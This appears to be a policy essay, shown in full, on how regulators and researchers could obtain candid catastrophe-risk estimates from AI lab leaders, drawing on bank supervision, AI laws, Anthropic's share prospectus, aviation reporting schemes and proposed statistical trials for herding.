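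*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig) found that default rates on German loans were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than banks had estimated to their regulators. The banks had charged higher interest on the same loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos) compared estimates from banks that had lent jointly to the same borrower, and found that banks short of capital reported lower probabilities of default than their partners did.

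This evidence from banks is probably the best available on how companies report probabilities to a regulator who will act on them. It isn't encouraging, because the banks understated the risk even though loans default often enough for a regulator to check the estimates. A regulator of AI labs could still use the researchers' methods. It could compare different leaders' estimates of the same event, as Plosser and Santos did, or compare a leader's estimate with the lab's behaviour. If a chief executive reported a 1% risk while trying to buy insurance against a much larger one, the regulator could ask for an explanation.

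### What current law requires

No law in California, New York or the European Union requires anything quite like the form above, but all three have some of the legal mechanisms it would need.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it ask for a probability? | No | No | Yes, but words will do |
| Whose judgment does it record? | The company's | The company's | The company's, with senior managers overseeing |
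| Who may read the reports? | Staff of the state's Office of Emergency Services with a specific need to know | Authorised staff of a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and agencies it chooses | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| Can public-records requests reach them? | No | Apparently not | People can ask, but the Commission can refuse on commercial grounds |

SB 53 became law in September 2025. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or a model evading control. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of such risk from using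 its models internally, normally every three months. The law doesn't set a percentage for "material". One lab might call a 1% risk material while another ignores it, and the state's staff couldn't tell from the summaries.

The staff can't easily check the summaries either. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general.

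New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the final version moved closer to California's law. Both laws require similar quarterly summaries, but they treat confidentiality differently. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the new office pass summaries to other government bodies and requires it to consider sending them to the state's attorney general. California's law explicitly allows this kind of sharing for incident and whistleblower reports, but doesn't mention sharing the risk summaries.

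New York also exempts the risk reports from its freedom-of-information law, but the exemption cites section 1421 of the act, while the duty to submit the summaries is in section 1422. A journalist might challenge the exemption in court on that ground, though the legislature's intention to cover the summaries seems clear enough.

Both states forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Neither law limits this ban to official filings, so it could plausibly cover what a chief executive says in an interview on the company's behalf. If the states added a question about probability, a leader who wrote 25% on the form and said 5% on television would give the attorney general evidence. IRMI, an insurance publisher, gives New York's maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million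 for each later one. These amounts are small, but a violation might also cause considerable embarrassment. Leaders could most easily avoid the risk by writing their public number on the confidential form, as economists seem to do in the Philadelphia Fed's survey.

From 2027, California must publish a yearly report of pooled, anonymised information, but only about serious incidents that have already happened. New York's yearly report starts in 2028 and may also include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office can also write rules that add reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask labs for probabilities and publish a median without a new law, although a lab could challenge such a rule.

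The EU comes closest to asking for catastrophe estimates. Its AI Act puts duties on companies that provide the most advanced models, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), from 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

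Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk. They may give a percentage range or use words such as "unlikely" or "moderate", like the executives in the Bank of England's Systemic Risk Survey. An office that received "unlikely" from eight companies could not average the answers. The companies also estimate when they will have a model in a more dangerous category than any they have now, and METR (2025) includes a section for these dates in a framework that companies can adapt. The Code lets a company take account of forecasts it produced with its competitors. That may improve the dates, but a reader could then learn very little from the companies' agreement.

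### Congress and Amodei's plan

By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three larger proposals, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| Proposal | Main backer or status | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
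| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators work inside the labs, and developers are liable for unintended harm to outsiders |

The SAFE AI draft would also let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

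Amodei set out his own plan in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. He also suggests that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The plan is an outline for legislation and has no legal force. Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even without a law, according to Mowshowitz, but wants the other measures to bind the whole industry.

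These powers would discourage leaders from giving high estimates, since the regulator could cite a high estimate as a reason to block that leader's model. Evaluators inside the labs would help counter this, because an officer tempted to write 2% would know that an evaluator had seen the same test results and could ask how they fitted with that figure. If Congress ever did require probabilities, it would make sense to put the evaluators in place first.

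Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets the rules written for its own benefit.

Labs already help write the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would have overridden so much state law that he doubted it was better than passing nothing. A federal law like this could end the reports California now collects, depending on how Congress worded it.

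### Anthropic's share prospectus

Anthropic has already had to write about catastrophe under a threat much more serious than a $1 million fine. On 26 October 2026 it published the prospectus for its share sale. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing. The section ran to nearly 70,000 words, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, while Meta's had fewer than 16,000.

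ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from sufficiently advanced AI if developers don't build and run it with appropriate safeguards. Anthropic also concedes that its own safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got round some of them. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and possibly of the whole insurance industry.

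The warning gives no probability. Nolan mentions it alongside Amodei's spoken 10–25% but reports no number from the filing. "Could" is compatible with both 0.1% and 25%, and the doubt about insurers concerns the size of the harm rather than its likelihood. The warning is also about AI without appropriate safeguards, whereas Amodei's reported figures carried no such condition. An investor who had read the filing and heard the interviews couldn't tell whether the two agreed.

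Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger quite a lot. He complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats controlling its models mostly as an ordinary problem. In his view, Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Mills, however, calls the filing unusually candid. The two judgments can be reconciled, because the filing is startling compared with other companies' prospectuses but rather mild compared with what Anthropic's own staff had said in September.

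Companies have a reasonable defence for not giving a probability. US securities rules require a company to describe the important things that make its shares risky, but not to estimate how likely each one is. Investors who lose money can sue over a false statement or an important omission, and the company's directors and banks can be liable too. A company therefore takes a much bigger legal risk by omitting a warning than by adding one. A probability would also give a hostile lawyer a specific figure to challenge. Established public companies have some legal protection for their forecasts, but it doesn't cover a first sale of shares.

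US law has a rule against something very like herding. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a stated opinion can be a false statement if the speaker doesn't hold it. If a company reported in a prospectus that management put the risk at 5%, but the chief executive had written 25% in emails, investors could argue that the 5% was false. But the rule applies only to opinions that a company states. Faced with liability, Anthropic said a great deal about the risk without giving a number, and other labs would probably do the same unless a form required one.

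The State of AI argued in September that Anthropic could talk about existential risk with unusually few consequences until the risk had to go into a document that officers and directors sign. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) spoofed such a document, giving the board a "Calamity Calibration Committee."

Investors didn't seem to mind the warning in Anthropic's prospectus. According to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), the company raised $81.3 billion, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price on 19 November, their first day of trading. Share prices don't measure how likely investors think extinction is, but the sale suggests that leaders have less to fear from frightened investors than they might suppose. Nobody has tested how investors would react to a figure of 25% on page one.

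### Where people have reported candidly

The Federal Reserve gets useful confidential answers from banks it supervises. Four times a year, it asks senior loan officers at up to 80 large American banks and the US offices of some foreign banks whether their banks have tightened or eased lending standards. It publishes the totals and keeps each bank's answers confidential. Lown and Morgan's *The Credit Cycle and the Business Cycle* (2006) found that the answers helped predict lending and economic output.

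The loan officers may not be entirely frank, though. Over long periods, many more of them have reported tightening than easing, and lending standards can't tighten forever. Perhaps they don't like telling a supervisor that they have loosened their standards. They also report what their bank did in the past three months, which is much easier to do honestly than estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

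Confidential supervision can also hide a problem from everyone else. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Depositors didn't know about them because the law keeps such findings secret to prevent bank runs. The Fed published them the following month in its review of the failure. A lab leader could conclude that a regulator may hear about a danger and still not act in time, and that confidential papers can become public very quickly after something goes wrong.

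Aviation solved part of this problem by separating the people who read reports from the people who punish. On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain after a misunderstanding, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped a crash after the same misunderstanding, but United had warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

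NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the collection of reports in 1976. Its staff remove the names and publish what others can learn from the reports. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports as evidence against the people who filed them, except after accidents and crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have since filed well over a million reports.

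A similar body could collect catastrophe estimates from lab leaders and pass only the pooled figures and anonymous reasons to the regulator. Leaders would then have little reason to understate the risk from their own labs, since nobody with power over them would see their individual answers, though they could still try to shift the median. If one leader wrote 50%, the regulator couldn't question that leader about it. Pilots get immunity in exchange for their reports, so lab leaders might reasonably ask for a promise that no court could use their answers against them.

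American law already has a version of this promise for official statistics. When an agency collects information under the federal statistical confidentiality law, it may not use the answers for regulation or law enforcement, and an official who deliberately leaks any of them can go to prison for up to five years. But Congress can withdraw such promises, as it did in 1942 when it lifted the confidentiality of census records for the duration of the war.

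### The cryptography warning

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had already reported this serious danger privately to the US government. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, and they see no immediate threat to the public.

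The warning seems to have had an effect before the labs told the public about it. On 2 December, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer standards. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the Americans, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. So rival labs will tell a government about a danger they found themselves, even when the news is awkward for them. Reports of findings that two labs made separately are also worth more than two opinions that may share a source.

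Government mathematicians can check a lab's report of a weakness in an algorithm, so the lab gains little by exaggerating, and if it keeps quiet, a rival may report the same weakness. Nobody can check an estimate such as a 25% chance of catastrophe in the same way. The closest equivalent would be to check the test results behind the estimate, which is a good reason for the form to ask for them.

The government's reaction may still discourage the next report. According to The New York Times, the National Security Agency asked both labs to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The labs' statement did not announce a pause. The agency may have had good reasons, but a lab leader deciding whether to write 10% or 30% on a confidential form would probably remember that the government asked two labs to stop work after they reported a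 danger.

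## Whether executives would take part and what a trial could show

Lab leaders could turn down any of these designs except a legally required report. Their companies' record with voluntary surveys gives a rough idea of how many might agree, although those surveys went to companies and mainly covered company policy.

### Which companies have answered

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions of an index that grades AI companies on safety. For each edition, it sent the companies a questionnaire and published each company's replies under its name. The counts below come from the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025), *AI Safety Index* (2025) and *AI Safety Index* (2026). Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, changed its name to Z.ai in 2025.

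| Edition | Companies graded | Companies that answered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 2 (xAI, Zhipu AI) |
| July 2025 | 7 | 3 (OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI) |
| December 2025 | 8 | 5 (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai) |
| July 2026 | 9 | 5 (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai) |

The institute kept adding companies, so the totals understate how fast participation has risen. Of the six companies it graded in 2024, two answered that year and five answered in 2026. In 2024, OpenAI declined to share anything, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent only links to documents they had already published. xAI stopped answering in 2026.

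Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said of the higher turnout that "it shows that they care" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The companies may also have taken part to protect their grades. In 2024 the institute lowered the transparency grade of any company that didn't engage with the survey, and it still counts participation as one of its indicators. A confidential survey could offer similar credit by publishing a list of participants, as the Philadelphia Fed does.

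Companies' willingness to take part also seems to depend on who is asking. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the companies that wrote their own transparency reports for a Stanford index that December. OpenAI and Google wrote their own and also answered the Future of Life Institute that winter. Anthropic and xAI answered the institute but left Stanford's researchers to write their reports. Meta wrote its own report but did not answer the institute.

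Some of the published replies were unflattering. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it had no written policy requiring it to notify outside authorities when a model exceeded its own limit for unacceptable risk. Others were less forthcoming. Zhipu AI, asked in 2024 what powers its board had, replied that this was "not convenient to disclose". When the institute asked xAI whether it had an internal audit team, the answer began, "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings". An organiser who wanted a chief executive's own estimate would have to make sure that nobody else had answered instead.

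In 2024 the Future of Life Institute asked companies for one probability, the highest chance of a global catastrophe from their own AI that they would accept without pausing development. This is a tolerance threshold, like those in the AI Risk Barometer, so a company could answer 1% whether it thought the actual risk was 0.1% or 30%. Zhipu AI also said that it ran full Delphi processes, a formal elicitation method, with independent experts before large decisions.

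### What leaders and staff have signed

Lab leaders have been willing to sign joint statements that contain no numbers. The Future of Life Institute records that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Far fewer leaders supported an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The institute counted fifteen current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the signers, but none of those companies' leaders. The chief executive of Z.ai did sign.

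On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, and the programmer Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included several lab leaders, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI backed the letter's aim in a statement that thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced.

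*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from the first day, has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, so nearly a quarter withheld their names. This is a surprisingly large share for such a mild letter. The letter didn't ask any company to slow down at that point (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and some of the signers' own bosses had signed it by name. The list gives an employer for each unnamed signer, so the organisers had presumably checked who they were. If so, their signatures were confidential rather than anonymous in the sense used here.

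Signers withheld their names more often in a 2024 letter that criticised the companies directly. According to The Hill, six of the 13 signers, all current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, stayed anonymous. The signers wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Thirteen people are too few to prove much, but the result is consistent with what one would expect, which is that more people hide their names when the message is riskier.

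Signing a letter is still much easier than giving a number. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or at 50% could all want tools for slowing down. Coxon and Hubinger both signed the July letter by name, and that drew little attention to either. They became news in September, when Coxon gave a date and Hubinger gave a percentage.

Individuals have occasionally gone further by publishing forecasts that could later be scored. In 2022 Christiano put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI reached that standard in 2025, so Yudkowsky got the better score. But Christiano wasn't on OpenAI's board when he made the forecast, and neither man had investors to reassure.

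Musk has had at least one chance to bet. After he predicted in April 2024 that AI would soon be smarter than any human, the psychologist Gary Marcus offered to bet $1 million that he was wrong, and an entrepreneur raised the offer to $10 million. Musk didn't publicly accept. We can infer little about his confidence from this, since neither sum would matter to him and accepting would have given a critic publicity.

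### Why a leader might refuse

A leader's lawyers would probably object to taking part before the leader did. To win a securities fraud case in the United States, investors generally have to show that a company misled them and that it did so knowingly or recklessly. If a chief executive tells investors that the risk of catastrophe is small but writes 40% on a survey form, the form could help prove both points. Anthropic avoided this problem in its prospectus by giving no probability.

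The form could become public through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other and from third parties. Lab leaders saw this happen in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which made public some of the founders' old emails and parts of the private diary of Greg Brockman, the company's president.

A university's promise of secrecy might not hold either. In the 2000s, researchers for Boston College promised former paramilitaries in Northern Ireland that their interviews would stay secret until they died. American courts later made the college give British investigators some of the recordings, although some of the speakers were still alive. The investigators were working on a murder case. A judge might be less willing to order the release of survey answers in a dispute about share prices, but a cautious lawyer wouldn't rely on that.

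Competition law is a weaker reason to refuse. It limits what rivals can tell each other about matters such as prices and future output, and a catastrophe estimate is neither. The reasons behind the estimate could be more sensitive, because a leader might mention a release date or plans for a larger model. Using the labs' average estimate to agree on slower development would also be a problem, because competitors would be jointly limiting what they produce.

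US competition agencies used to treat information surveys as fairly safe if an outside party ran them, at least five companies took part, and the published data was pooled and at least three months old. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023, so lawyers now have less to rely on. But Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and their industry body said in February 2026 that they had done so, according to the Future of Life Institute. The agreement is narrow and doesn't obviously cover probability estimates.

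An executive's estimate could leak without a court order, because a percentage is easy to remember and repeat. The group is also small enough that readers might guess who gave which answer.

Somebody would use whatever estimate a trial produced. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants labs to show that the yearly risk of losing control of AI is below one in a hundred million. In a statement quoted in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), he objected that company leaders admit to risks as high as one in three, and that "they can neither justify nor improve those numbers". A leader who said 10% over ten years would be admitting to about 1% a year, a million times Russell's limit.

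A high estimate also helps people who think the labs are exaggerating the danger. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French lab Mistral, has argued that some large companies use inflated fears to lobby for rules that would shut out smaller rivals. A low estimate would be safer for an executive until something went wrong, and then reporters would quote it in their coverage.

Some leaders may not be free to decide whether to take part. Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had instructed DeepSeek not to speak to the media without approval. To get eight willing leaders, an organiser might therefore have to leave out China or count several leaders from the same American lab.

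### Why a leader might accept

A confidential survey would let leaders say what they think without having to defend it publicly. It would most help those whose views differ from their company's, such as a chief scientist who is more worried than the chief executive. The July letter had 267 unnamed signers, which shows that some staff will speak when their names are withheld and their employer broadly agrees with them. Leaders have more to lose, so the letter is only weak evidence about how they would act.

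Leaders who want common rules might also want all labs to be asked the same question. Lawmakers could use the answers more easily than today's public numbers, and estimates from several rivals would be harder to dismiss as one company's marketing.

Perhaps the best reason for executives to take part is that nobody would have to go first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to a game in which everyone would be better off if all slowed down together, but each loses by slowing down alone. Altman said that month, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", to give society time to adapt. But the Future of Life Institute noted that each company that has endorsed the option of a pause has made it conditional on others stopping too.

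Giving an honest number creates a milder version of the same problem. If only one leader publishes 30%, journalists will ask why that company is still building AI, and rivals can look calmer by comparison. An organiser could promise to publish nothing unless at least six of the eight leaders answer. Each leader could then agree to answer if enough others do, which is how they already talk about a pause.

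The designs differ in which of these reasons matter most. The table's second column lists evidence, much of it indirect, and the last two columns are inferences.

| Design | Evidence on taking part | Likely reason to refuse (inference) | Likely reason to accept (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey that withholds names | Five of nine companies answered a survey that named them, and 267 staff signed a letter without their names | A court order, a leak or a good guess could expose the answer | Cover for candour |
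| Sealed simultaneous answers | Leaders of rival labs have signed joint statements, none of which gave a probability | Publishing names would create evidence for lawsuits | Nobody has to go first |
| Scored forecasts | Leaders make dated predictions in public but rarely attach probabilities | A bad score is embarrassing, and a forecast might reveal company plans | A good record would earn trust |
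| Bets | Musk did not publicly accept Marcus's offer | Insider-trading rules, and the look of profiting from disaster | Little, since the money hardly matters to them |
| Confidential reports to regulators | Anthropic and OpenAI privately told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography | The regulator could use the number against the lab, though refusal might be illegal | The same duty would apply to every rival |

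Confidential surveys and sealed answers look easiest to start with, partly because an organiser can combine them. Bets look hardest.

### Asking the same question in private

If enough leaders agreed, an organiser could test for herding by comparing what they say in public with what they say in private:

1. Record the estimate that each leader has given in public.
2. For each leader, work out the average of the other leaders' public estimates.
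3. Ask each leader the same question again, confidentially.
4. Count the leaders whose private answers lie further from the others' average than their public answers do.

Suppose a leader has said 15% in public and the others average 10%. If the leader's private answer is 21%, the distance from the average grows from five points to eleven, as one would expect if the leader had shaded the public answer toward the average. Comparing the two answers doesn't require knowing whether a catastrophe will happen, so this method works where the S test can't.

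If leaders weren't shading their public answers, private answers might be about equally likely to lie further away or closer. A sign test treats each leader as a coin toss on that assumption. Its p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, by luck alone. For all eight leaders moving away from the average, it is:

p = 2 × (½)⁸ = 0.008

Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they take a result seriously.

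| Leaders who changed their answer | Leaders who moved away from the average | p |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.06 |

With eight leaders, a single exception would keep the trial from detecting herding. Suppose herding is common, so that each leader independently has an 80% chance of giving a private answer further from the average. All eight would do so only 17% of the time, so the trial would miss the herding 83% of the time.

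Leaders who repeat their public number don't count in either direction. If three of the eight do so, the p-value can't fall below 0.06, even if the other five all move away. Several leaders might well repeat their number, as economists seem to do in the Philadelphia Fed's survey.

A clear result could also expose the leaders who took part. If the organiser announced that all eight had moved further from the average, readers would know that each had given one estimate in public and a different one in private. They wouldn't know the private numbers, but a lawyer would know which documents to request. Leaders who realised this beforehand would be least likely to take part if their private and public estimates differed.

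### What else could move the answers

Even if all eight leaders gave private answers further from the average, that would not prove herding, because the coin-toss assumption is wrong for leaders whose public answers are close to the average. Suppose the others average 14%, and a leader says 15% in public and 12% in private. The distance grows from one point to two, but the leader may just have been imprecise. A leader exactly at the average can only move away from it. The organiser could estimate how much answers vary by chance by asking the question again a week later under the same conditions.

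The choice of scale can also reverse a result. If the others average 20% and a leader says 10% in public and 35% in private, the private answer is further from the average in percentage points (15 versus 10) but slightly closer in log-odds (0.77 versus 0.81). Both scales are defensible, so the organiser should choose one and publish the choice before collecting answers.

Exaggeration can distort the test's result. A leader who exaggerates in public should give a private answer closer to the average than the public one, which is the reverse of herding. If four leaders herd and four exaggerate, the count is four to four, the same split we would expect from eight honest leaders with slightly changeable opinions. A leader might also exaggerate in private to shift the published result, as the Fed's non-voters may have done, and that would look like herding in public.

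Leaders may have changed their minds since their last interview. If they all became a little more worried after the same incident, those above the average would move away from it and those below would mostly move closer. In the earlier list of eight estimates from 1% to 50%, adding one point to every answer would move three leaders away and five closer. A shared rise in worry would therefore be more likely to hide herding than to look like it. The organiser could collect both answers in the same week, but leaders would then remember their first answer and might feel they had to match it.

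Wording is probably the most serious practical problem. Step 1 assumes that every leader has already answered a precise question in public, and hardly any have. If an organiser privately asks Amodei for the probability of a billion deaths by 2036 and he says 8%, the difference from his public 25% could be entirely due to the change in question. The organiser would first have to persuade each leader to answer the new question in public, which is asking for much more than a confidential reply.

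The leaders who refuse are unlikely to be a random selection. Those whose private and public estimates differ most have the most to lose, so the leaders who agree may be the ones who were already candid. An organiser should at least report how many refused. If all six participants moved away, the p-value would be 0.03, but if two other leaders had refused, the result might not hold for the whole group.

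Leaders may also shade their private answers to please the organiser or in case the answers leak. The trial can show that leaders say different things to different audiences, but not whether they believe their private answers, or whether they changed their public ones for fear of looking foolish or to reassure investors.

### Randomising questions and staff

Random assignment would deal with several of these problems, but assigning four of the eight leaders to answer by name and four to answer confidentially would hardly help. There are only 70 ways to make that split, so even if every named answer were closer to the consensus than every confidential one, the p-value would be 2/70, or about 0.03.

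Randomising the questions would make better use of the same people. Each leader could answer ten new questions about AI risks, each printed with the median answer from an outside expert panel. For each leader, a computer would randomly choose five questions to be answered under the leader's name and five to be answered confidentially. If naming makes leaders herd, their named answers should lie closer to the panel's medians than their confidential ones.

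This would produce 80 answers instead of eight. No leader would answer the same question both publicly and confidentially, so a lawyer couldn't find two contradictory answers to it. But the 80 answers would contain much less information than answers from 80 people, because someone worried about one AI risk tends to worry about the others. For the same reason, readers could partly guess a leader's confidential answers from the published ones.

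Including senior staff would allow a larger trial. An organiser could ask them all the same question and randomly decide who answers by name and who answers confidentially. If naming makes people herd, the named answers should be closer together than the confidential ones. If naming halved the spread in log-odds, as shading halved the forecaster's distance from the prior in the opening example, about 20 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If it narrowed the spread by a fifth, each group would need about 160. These group sizes assume that log-odds follow a bell curve, and a few extreme answers would increase them.

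The organiser could also show a randomly chosen half of each group the median from an earlier round. If seeing the median moves named and unnamed answers towards it equally, staff are probably learning from it. If it moves the named answers further, fear for reputation is a better explanation. Hinton's remarks left this distinction unclear, but testing it needs a large sample, because detecting a difference between two effects takes roughly four times as many people as detecting one effect of the same size. For a one-fifth change in spread, that would be almost 1,300 people, more than signed the July letter on its first day.

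Recruiting participants would be hard. Many people would drop out on learning that their answers would appear under their names, so the named and unnamed groups would no longer be comparable. Asking everyone to accept either condition beforehand would prevent this, but the volunteers would then be people who don't much mind publicity, and the trial would underestimate the effect of naming. Confidentiality agreements might also require staff to get their employers' permission. Without a quota for each lab, the sample would be lopsided, since Anthropic employed 533 of the July letter's first 1,134 signers and OpenAI employed 330.

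Colleagues also talk to one another. If a named respondent discusses the question with an unnamed one, the difference between the groups shrinks. Assigning whole teams to one condition would reduce this effect, but the trial would need more people. With teams of ten whose members' answers are only slightly alike (a correlation of 0.1), it would need nearly twice as many.

Staff also face different pressures than their leaders do. An engineer who gives an alarming estimate may worry about a manager's reaction, while a chief executive may worry about investors and governments. When the Fed began publishing its transcripts, conformity increased more among newcomers than among veterans, so a trial with staff might overstate how much concern for reputation affects established leaders. It would probably understate the effect of wanting to please investors, whom most engineers rarely have to think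 about.
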